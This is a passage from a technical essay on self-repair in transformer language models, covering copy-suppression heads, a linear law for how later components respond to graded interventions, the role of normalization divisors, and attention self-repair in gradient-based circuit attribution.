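By far the best-understood eraser is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for the indirect object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what this head does on ordinary text. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

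The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's own score is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other key. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions on web text. "Negative name mover" thus describes one instance of a more general role.

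In the indirect object task, the name movers promote "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Ablating the name movers leaves the head less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions after this ablation.

While the name movers are writing "Mary", the negative heads attend more to that name, which lowers its score, and the backup name movers attend less to it and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, and each reversal raises the score for "Mary".

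The backup heads also seem to respond to some part of the name movers' output other than the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the signal that later heads use to form their queries, the contributions of most backup heads hardly changed. The experiment did not identify which part of the output controls them.

Training may produce copy suppression because it prevents simple repetition or keeps the model from being too confident, but the reason is uncertain. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. Either function would be useful on ordinary text. If a component exists to reduce the effects of other components, its apparent compensation when they are damaged is a side effect. That would help explain why networks can cope with damage that never occurs in use.

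### Varying the strength of an intervention

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that self-repair generally works this way. In their view, later components oppose a signal all the time, and an ablation only lifts that opposition. They note that an ablation compares just two states, with and without the component, so it can't show whether a later component switches on once the signal is weak enough or responds in proportion to the signal throughout. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

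Their scale uses pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Suppose a neuron that carries the verdict has activation a on one statement, and m is halfway between a and its activation on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to a value v is then an intervention of strength

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its ordinary value, at λ = 0 its activation no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

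Every standard ablation corresponds to a value of λ, but the experimenter doesn't choose that value. For the earlier neuron, which activates at 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, zero ablation gives λ = (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2 on a true statement. On a false one it gives λ = (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. But when a neuron responds almost equally to both statements, a − m is tiny and λ can be large, reaching 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. Resample ablation with statements from the same task tends to give a λ near 1 or −1, depending on whether the substitute statement has the same verdict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from this uncontrolled variation in strength. This is plausible, but they did not test it on the ordinary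 text where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

### The law E(λ) = own + γλ

To measure a later component's contribution at a given strength, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. They changed the verdict neurons by a matching amount in the partner run. This measures a total effect, because the layers after the component can still respond. They found that the contribution E follows a straight line:

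E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0, when the verdict neurons no longer distinguish the statements. This contribution must therefore come from information that reaches the component by other routes. The slope γ measures how strongly the component passes on the verdict neurons' signal, and in which direction. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

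One counterweight is a neuron in Llama-3-8B that lowers the scores of words such as "lie" and "lying". Its fitted line has own = −0.015 and γ = −0.032. In the ordinary run, the line predicts an effect of −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047 (the measured average was about −0.05), so the neuron slightly opposes the correct verdict. At λ = −1, it predicts −0.015 + 0.032 = 0.017 (measured average about 0.02), so the neuron supports the correct verdict. The sign changes because the neuron opposes the verdict neurons' signal in both cases, and at λ = −1 that signal points to the wrong verdict.

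Sixty-eight of the 81 later components had reliable slopes; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues selected all 81 because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components.

The researchers fitted each line to measurements at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at two new strengths, ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. Depending on the model, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new strengths. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, measured in units of the statistical uncertainty. The straight line is therefore a good approximation but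 not exact, though adding curvature barely changed the estimated slopes. Because the new strengths lay between the old ones, the test mainly shows that the response is smooth within the normal range.

Before any ablation, the weights give some indication of the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that a verdict neuron writes with the vectors that each later component uses to read the stream. Components whose reading vectors were better aligned with the neuron's vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment predicts how components rank but not the size or sign of their slopes, and it doesn't capture influence through attention patterns. It also tracks a component's contribution in the ordinary run about as well as it tracks the slope.

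The same components responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so pretraining had already produced the pattern. The final normalization could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons the researchers checked.

It is less clear how much of self-repair the law covers. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the responding components restored 6 to 11% of the margin that the intervention destroyed, compared with 11 to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. Both ranges are far below the roughly 70% that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one true/false task and measured the verdict only at the token immediately after the prompt, so the law may not extend from one-word verdicts to longer answers.

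### Dormant backups

Both sides can agree that frozen weights keep each component's function fixed but still disagree about the function's shape. For example, a backup component might stay inactive until the signal falls below some threshold.

But a straight line does not rule out every backup. The table compares three made-up components as the output of an earlier component P falls from 1 to 0. N is the eraser from the earlier examples, B is the backup from those examples, and T is a backup with a threshold.

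| Component | P = 1 | P = 0.75 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.25 | P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = −0.7 × P | −0.7 | −0.525 | −0.35 | −0.175 | 0 |
| B = max(0, 1 − P) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| T = max(0, 0.5 − P) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Only T departs from a straight line. B follows one with a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would count it as a counterweight, although it writes nothing while P is intact. In this range B equals 1 − P. B can be described as a backup whose output grows as P fails, or as constant support of 1 that P normally cancels. Both descriptions give the same equation, so no experiment within this range could distinguish them.

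Ahmad and colleagues' results include a similar case. A Mistral neuron that raises words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. Its fitted line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the ordinary run, 0.095 at λ = 0 and 0.188 at λ = −1. A researcher who looked only at the intact network would probably dismiss this neuron as irrelevant.

The backup name movers are the standard example of dormant components, so Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They exchanged the two names in each sentence and changed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps. Seven of the ten later-layer heads they examined, including backup heads 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9, followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response, but all ten heads responded reliably when the researchers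 measured contributions slightly differently.

This is good evidence that several backup heads respond in proportion instead of switching on at a threshold. Gong and colleagues also measured gradual growth in the backups' output, which supports the same conclusion. But this evidence doesn't show that these heads oppose the right answer in the intact network. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight backups together raised the margin before the ablation and raised it more afterwards. The backups' negative slope means they contribute less while the name movers are active. "Standing opposition" describes head 10.7 well, but "standing dependence" would be more accurate for the backups.

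Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out true dormancy elsewhere. They say a component that barely responded to the signal in the intact network and became active only under ablation would contradict their account. Their search could have missed such components because it covered only those with recognizable labels on the true/false task and only published heads on the other task.

### Whether the slope is a fixed property

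If the law holds, a counterweight resembles N in that its rule stays the same even when its contribution changes sign. The Llama neuron has the same slope of −0.032 whether it opposes or supports the verdict. A researcher who has measured the line at a few strengths can predict the contribution at others within the normal range. A function with a threshold, like T's, would be just as fixed but harder to discover, because measurements above the threshold would not show what happens below it.

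However, the slope combines several steps, some of them in other components, so it can change when those components do. For example, when Ahmad and colleagues changed only the two name movers, head 11.10's contribution fell and then rose, and a line fitted it poorly. When they also changed head 10.7 along the same scale, the response became nearly straight, and the slope went from −0.07 to −0.27.

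McDougall and colleagues had already described a mechanism that could explain this. When head 10.7 suppresses a token, the network predicts that token less strongly, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. Head 11.10's response to the name movers therefore depends on what head 10.7 does, even though head 11.10's own weights never change. The law describes this response well only if the experimenter also controls head 10.7. A slope measured without that control is like a reduced-form coefficient, because it includes the influence of head 10.7.

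Models with two verdict neurons show a similar dependence. Changing both neurons affected the later components more than changing either alone. Under weak interventions, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, so adding slopes measured separately for each neuron would underestimate the combined response.

### The iterative-inference hypothesis

Neither the law nor the dormant-backup picture explains why several components can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda suggest an explanation they call the iterative-inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional prediction and many components each reduce the difference between it and the correct next token. Suppose earlier components have written a signal that the next token should be a name. The first head that can respond supplies the name and also writes a second signal, indicating that the name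 has been supplied. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal stays in the stream, and a later head can respond to it.

Some evidence fits this view. Other researchers have found that a transformer's intermediate layers already contain rough versions of its final prediction. When Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium and added the result to the stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell, and larger multiples reduced it more. They suggest that such a head may be writing a signal that its task no longer needs doing. It also fits that the backup heads can move names in ordinary text, and that they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied.

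Other evidence does not fit the hypothesis. Some heads do more, not less, when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. S-inhibition heads perform one step in a longer circuit, and that step is hard to describe as a small improvement to a running prediction. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and accept that many heads may not work this way.

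McDougall and colleagues' experiment also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which the backup heads respond to how strongly the stream already predicts "Mary". If they did, removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output should have affected them more than it did. A separate signal that the job is done could still explain their behaviour, but nobody has isolated one.

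The hypothesis is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' law, since a component that does less when earlier components have done more will have a negative slope. It would also explain what they found when they disturbed the verdict with a learned change to many layers at once, instead of changing the verdict neurons. Fifteen of the components that had opposed the verdict or done nothing in the ordinary run supported it under the learned change, under the change to the verdict neurons, and under both together. This suggests that these components respond to the state of the prediction rather than to the loss of a particular neuron.

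If the hypothesis is right, each head follows a fixed conditional rule, such as "copy the name unless an earlier head has done so". The label "name mover" leaves out the condition, so it can become inaccurate for a later head when an earlier head changes. The name movers and their backups would share one role, and their order in the network would largely determine which of them perform it on a given run.

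## Normalization layers as a link between all components

Self-repair can occur even when ablating a component doesn't change what the other components write. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

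### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Most language models use one of two kinds of normalization, which Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sets side by side. For a stream x with H entries at one token position, they are

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ × x / √((x₁² + … + x_H²) / H)

Here μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns γ and β during training and applies them to each entry separately. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and Llama uses RMSNorm.

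Researchers can merge γ, β and the subtraction of μ into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. They can't merge the division, because the divisor depends on the stream. Every component that writes to a position affects the divisor there, and the divisor scales everything that the next layer reads. GPT-2 normalizes the stream before every attention layer, every MLP layer and the unembedding, so GPT-2 small has 25 normalization layers.

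In the example from the first section, the outputs of components A, B and C added up to (7, 1), the divisor was 5, and the logit for "Mary" was 3. Removing B changes the stream to (3, 3) and the divisor to √((9 + 9)/2) = 3.

| Run | Divisor | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| B set to zero | 3 | 4.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
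| B set to zero, divisor held at 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

B's direct effect was 1.2, but ablating B leaves the logit at 3. A and C still write the same vectors, and the smaller divisor fully offsets the loss of B's contribution. In a real model, one head is a much smaller part of the stream, so ablating it changes the divisor by a few percent instead of 40%.

### How a smaller divisor restores a logit

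Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for this effect in the simplest case, where no attention head or MLP layer comes after the ablated head. Let r be the final stream, L the unembedding vector for the correct token, and S the divisor. The logit is then (r · L) / S. If the ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the divisor to S′, the new logit is (r · L + Δh · L) / S′. Subtracting the old logit gives

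change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where the direct effect is measured with the original divisor. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

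The amount restored is 0.29, which is 2% of the 14.5 that the rest of the network contributed, so it would be the same whether or not another component can do the head's job. But it changes with how researchers score the answer. Rushing and Nanda measure each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. If researchers instead score the margin between two tokens, that margin replaces the logit in the formula. With the average margin of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found on the indirect object task, the first term would be 0.07 instead of 0.30.

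Normalization repairs the logit only if the ablation shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation usually does this because components often write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points the same way as the stream shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. They tested this on head 11.2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The normalization divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

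Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the final normalization comes after this layer in Pythia, so no backup or eraser could have caused this. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the divisor much more than the other methods did for one last-layer head, but for another, all the methods changed it by about the same amount.

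### The 30% and 4.5% estimates

To measure how much normalization matters in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the repair to the final normalization. This remainder was around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, averaged over the tokens where each head mattered most.

They present the 30% figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. On some tokens the remainder was many times the direct effect, so they counted anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. They note that, because of this capping, the figure could partly reflect normalization restoring more than the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of the direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another, and these can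 differ a lot. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the network restores 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from normalization, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues measured the size of the final stream on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models to get their limit of 4.5% on how much of a neuron's change normalization could explain. If only the divisor changed, a neuron's new contribution would be its old one times S/S′. The neurons they checked switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. Multiplying by S/S′ can't cause this, because S/S′ is always positive.

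The 4.5% comes from a Qwen neuron that contributed −2.86 in the ordinary run. Under the strongest intervention, at λ = −7, the stream grew and S/S′ fell to 0.89. Normalization alone would have changed the contribution by (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.31, but the observed change was 6.94. At λ = −1, the edge of the natural range, normalization explained at most 0.6% of the change in any neuron checked. In half of the cases examined, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

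The two estimates are compatible because they measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a lost direct effect comes back when the model rescales the whole logit. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the change in a single neuron's contribution comes from rescaling that contribution. A divisor that shrinks by about 2% adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but changes a contribution of −0.05 by only 0.001.

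The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron's activation towards its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. Suppose the neuron writes 1 in one direction and the other components write 3 at right angles to it. Deleting the neuron's output shortens the stream from (1, 3) to (0, 3), but reversing it gives (−1, 3), which is as long as before. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound doesn't apply to deletions, where they would still control for the divisor. So their result shows that normalization doesn't cause counterweights' behaviour, but not that it is unimportant when researchers ablate whole heads.

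### Freezing the divisors during an ablation

One way to control for normalization is to save each divisor from the intact run and reuse it in the ablated run. In the made-up example, holding the divisor at 5 makes the logit fall from 3 to 1.8, and this drop of 1.2 equals B's direct effect.

Gong and colleagues froze the divisors at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small to check whether conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backups, was only detecting a change of scale. If it had been, freezing the divisors should have made the known backup name movers harder to find, but the method's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. It was 0.978 when they also froze the means that LayerNorm subtracts.

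With normalization's influence removed, the backups kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, which suggests that they respond to the loss of the name movers mostly, but not entirely, through routes other than normalization. The ablation effects of heads not known to be backups had barely changed on average when the name movers were missing, but now they shrank. Normalization had therefore been inflating these heads' scores, and removing its influence made the backups stand out more.

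Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the divisors or avoiding zero ablation. They had first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but the normalization result made them suspect that some of it is only a side effect of pushing the network into unusual states. Freezing the divisors lets a researcher see how the other components responded to the ablation. But a researcher who wants to predict how a damaged model will perform has to let the divisors change, as they would in the damaged model.

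### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Heimersheim removed the division from GPT-2 small by replacing each divisor with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Earlier work had found that the divisors vary little between prompts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. But replacing all of them at once broke the model irreparably, so Heimersheim replaced them one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each step, using about 500 million tokens in total.

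The resulting model was slightly worse than one given the same extra training with LayerNorm kept. Its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token, was 3.000 compared with 2.966 on OpenWebText, and 2.900 compared with 2.850 on the Pile. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

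*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. It added a training penalty that kept the size of the stream similar across token positions. The table shows the models' losses on OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | More training, LayerNorm kept | More training, LayerNorm removed |
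|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Training for longer did not close the gap. The models without LayerNorm can also fail badly on unfamiliar input. The XL model's median loss on the Pile was close to the original's, but its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because of three texts containing combinations of special characters absent from its training data.

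Removing LayerNorm makes direct effects exact. Researchers usually calculate a head's direct effect with the original divisor, as in the first section. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recalculating the divisor. In the original GPT-2 Small, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change. Without LayerNorm, the difference was zero because the divisor is constant.

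A second method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once. Removing LayerNorm did not make these estimates more accurate on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, so most of the error probably comes from other non-linear parts of the network rather than from LayerNorm, which some researchers had blamed.

If the divisor were constant, S/S′ would always be 1. The scale formula then predicts that ablating a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia would lower the logit by exactly the head's direct effect, with no self-repair. Backups and erasers could still respond to ablations in earlier layers. Repeating Rushing and Nanda's ablations on a model without LayerNorm would show how much repair remains.

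Confidence neurons lost their role altogether when LayerNorm was removed. These neurons, in the last MLP layer, affect how certain a model is about its next token without favouring particular tokens. The LessWrong post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains that they change the size of the final residual stream, so that the normalization scales all the logits up or down together. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. Ablating any of them increased the original model's loss but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. The extra training weakened these neurons even in the model that kept LayerNorm, but their effect disappeared completely only when LayerNorm's division was removed.

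Heimersheim argued that because GPT-2 works almost as well without LayerNorm, researchers who freeze the divisors are probably not missing important behaviour. The confidence neurons are an exception, since freezing the final divisor would hide nearly everything they do. The models without LayerNorm are also imperfect substitutes for the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token is normally almost ten times as large as at other positions, and this difference largely disappeared when LayerNorm was removed. Removing the division and retraining the model therefore changes the functions of other components too.

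### Including the divisor in the causal model

Whether normalization breaks modularity depends on whether the causal model has a variable for the divisor. For the example with A, B and C, such a model would be

stream = A + B + C

divisor = root mean square of the stream's entries

logit = (2 × first entry + 1 × second entry) / divisor

Setting B to zero overrides B's equation and leaves these three unchanged. The divisor is then an ordinary shared cause that B affects and that scales the contributions of A and C. Freezing the normalization is a second intervention, which sets the divisor to 5.

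Researchers may write the logit as 0.4 × first entry + 0.2 × second entry, without showing the divisor. This is correct in the intact run, but both coefficients include the divisor of 5, which depends on all three components. After B is set to zero, the coefficients should be 0.67 and 0.33. Like the 7 in the earlier equation Z = 7X, the values 0.4 and 0.2 are valid only while other parts of the system stay the same.

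The divisor is more like the air pressure in Cartwright's carburettor than like the chamber's geometry. The pressure affects both the airflow and the gas leaving the emulsion tube, but it appears as a variable in each law, so the two laws can still be separate.

Researchers can change the divisor separately from the stream, even though they can't change the stream's size while keeping the stream the same. The program calculates the divisor from the stream before using it, so researchers can overwrite that number and leave the stream alone, as Gong and colleagues did. No prompt would produce the resulting combination of stream and divisor.

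Including the divisors keeps the model modular but makes it much more complicated. GPT-2 small uses 25 divisors at each token position, or 350 for the 14 tokens of the sentence about Mary and John. Baroni and colleagues point out that the divisors connect each component to almost every later one. The circuit for the indirect object task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, but the other 118 also affect the divisors and so influence the inputs to the heads in the circuit. A diagram that omits these links can still be a good approximation when an intervention barely changes the size of the stream. But for a confidence neuron, the diagram would leave out the main route by which the neuron affects the output.

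## Competition between positions in softmax attention

A similar shared divisor links the positions that a single attention head reads from. If comparing a query with the keys gives the scores a₁ to aₙ, softmax gives position j the weight

s_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

The softmax denominator contains every score, so changing one score changes all the weights. Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.4, "John" 0.4 and all other positions a total of 0.2. If an earlier component lowers John's score until its weight is almost zero, Mary's weight rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, although Mary's own score hasn't changed. An S-inhibition head can therefore increase the name mover's attention to "Mary" by lowering only John's score.

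### Changing a score and changing a weight

Researchers can stop a head from reading a position by intervening before or after the softmax. They can do it before the softmax by making the position's score extremely negative. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this sets the position's weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one. If the position's original weight was s_j, the others grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s_j). Masking a position with a weight of 0.01 therefore increases the other weights by about 1%, while masking one with a weight of 0.9 makes them ten times larger.

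Setting a position's attention weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. Replacing the position's value vector with zeros has the same effect on the head's output. Changing a position's score before the softmax does alter the other weights, so *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) runs the score and value interventions as separate experiments.

Whether an experiment rescales the remaining attention weights after deleting others can affect its conclusion. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimates how many positions a model's attention must keep for its loss to stay within a set tolerance. In one test on Mistral-7B, the estimate was 9 positions when the experiment only deleted the other weights, and 11 when it also rescaled the remaining ones to sum to one.

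### Self-repair inside one head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this rescaling can hide a position's importance. In its example, a head attends to three positions with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0]. The table adds an intervention on a weight for comparison.

| Intervention | Weights | Head's output |
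|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Remove the first score | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Remove the second score | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Remove both scores | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Set the first weight to 0 after the softmax | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Removing either of the first two scores doesn't change the output, because its weight moves to a position with the same value. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call the compensation after a single removal attention self-repair, and compare the two positions to Pearl's riflemen, either of whom would kill the deserter alone. Attention self-repair needs only one head, unlike redundancy between heads.

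### Why the gradient vanishes

Many methods for finding circuits use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change, in place of ablations. Attention self-repair affects these methods too. Let z be the logit of the answer, and let g_k be the rate at which z rises when the weight s_k rises and the other weights stay fixed. Raising the score a_j raises its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_j s_k. Adding up the effects on z gives

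∂z/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j) g_j − Σ s_j s_k g_k

where the sum runs over every position k except j. Since the weights sum to one, 1 − s_j equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

If the positions that receive attention all carry the same information, their g's are equal and the differences between them are zero. Positions that carry different information have tiny weights, so they contribute almost nothing to the sum. The gradient is then close to zero, even if every g is large.

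The sum also equals g_j minus the weighted average of all the g's. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this difference an "advantage", a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than average. A score's gradient therefore measures whether its position is more useful than the positions it competes with. A position that is essential to the answer can still have no advantage over another that is equally essential.

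### Finding cases in language models

To look for such cases, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by g_j s_j, roughly how much each contributes to the answer, and took the top 1%. They kept the sets of weights in which at least two positions had a weight above 0.01. They counted a set as self-repair if the g's at these positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of their mean.

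Edin and colleagues found cases in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These are counts rather than proportions, and longer inputs offer more opportunities for cases to occur. The inputs averaged 78 tokens in one dataset and 1,184 in another. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers say they chose them only to get a countable set of examples.

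They then checked these cases by ablation, comparing the effect of removing the two largest scores together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger, in models from several families with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Looser thresholds added cases with less self-repair. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real models, but it doesn't show how much attention self-repair distorts a typical circuit, because the researchers had selected cases where the theory predicts a gap.

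### The temperature correction

To address this, Edin and colleagues change how gradients pass backwards through the softmax. They leave the forward pass unchanged, but compute the gradient with attention weights recalculated at a higher temperature. This means dividing all the scores by a number greater than one (they use 2), which makes the weights more even.

Suppose three weights are in the ratio 49 : 49 : 1 and the g's are 1, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.495 × 0.010 = 0.005 for the first score. Dividing the scores by 2 takes the square root of each number in the ratio, making it 7 : 7 : 1. The weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067, and the gradient rises to 0.031, about six times as much. The third position has a different value, so giving it more weight stops the gradient from vanishing.

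In the cases already identified, the corrected gradients approximated the joint ablation effect better than ordinary gradients did. A method called GIM combines this correction with two others. One freezes the normalization divisors, and the other halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because ordinary gradients count that input twice.

GIM did well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour on several tasks. One measure, CPR, is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. A CPR above 1 means the circuits typically favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if they leave out components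 that oppose it. A second measure, CMD, penalizes any departure from the full model's performance, and the two methods tied on it at 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it can penalize a method for correctly identifying components with negative effects.

These results don't show how much the temperature correction contributes. To find out, Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time on a task that needs less compute, ranking the words of a prompt by importance. The table averages their published scores over five models and six datasets. "Comprehensiveness" is how far the output falls as the top-ranked words are removed, and "sufficiency" is how far it falls as the lowest-ranked words are removed.

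| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature correction | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature correction adds much less than the other two. When Edin and colleagues added it alone to a standard gradient method, average comprehensiveness fell from 0.38 to 0.37. They conclude that the corrections work mainly in combination and expect the same pattern in circuit finding, but did not repeat the comparison there. Most of GIM's advantage may therefore have little to do with attention self-repair.

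### Joint and single perturbations

Edin and colleagues accept that researchers should estimate the joint effect only when a perturbation would change several competing scores, and the individual effect otherwise. Their method assumes that every perturbation changes all the competing scores, an assumption they call naive.

Within one head, changing the query can change every score computed from it, whereas changing the key at one position changes only that position's score. If another position can fully compensate when a component stops writing to one key, then zero is the correct value for the effect of that change. It is hard to work out which scores a component in an earlier layer will affect, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

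GIM's estimates of joint effects can be inaccurate for single components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) independently tested how well gradient methods predict the results of patching one component at a time. GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, its error for the five most important components was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that this does not count against GIM for its intended use. The test also evaluated GIM as a whole, so the temperature correction may not be the main cause of its larger errors.

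### Saturated attention

Gradients can also be close to zero even when a single perturbation has a large effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this happening when attention is saturated, meaning that a weight is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in its score hardly affect it.

Suppose a head reads two positions, with values 1 and 0, and the first score exceeds the second by 7. The output equals the first position's attention weight, 0.999, and its slope with respect to the first score is about 0.0009. A patch that lowers the first score by 14 puts it 7 below the second, and the output falls to 0.001. But attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in score and predicts a fall of about 0.013.

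Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key. They then multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, so they approximate only the part of the network after the softmax. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this method missed far fewer important queries and keys than attribution patching did.

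This fix does not remove attention self-repair, and should not, because it is meant to predict the result of patching one item. In the example with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], removing the first score lowers the first weight by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. The corrected estimate is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is what the ablation would show. Unlike saturation, which makes the gradient wrong about a single intervention, attention self-repair can occur even when the gradient is right about each single intervention but does not predict the effect of the joint one.

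### Attention sinks

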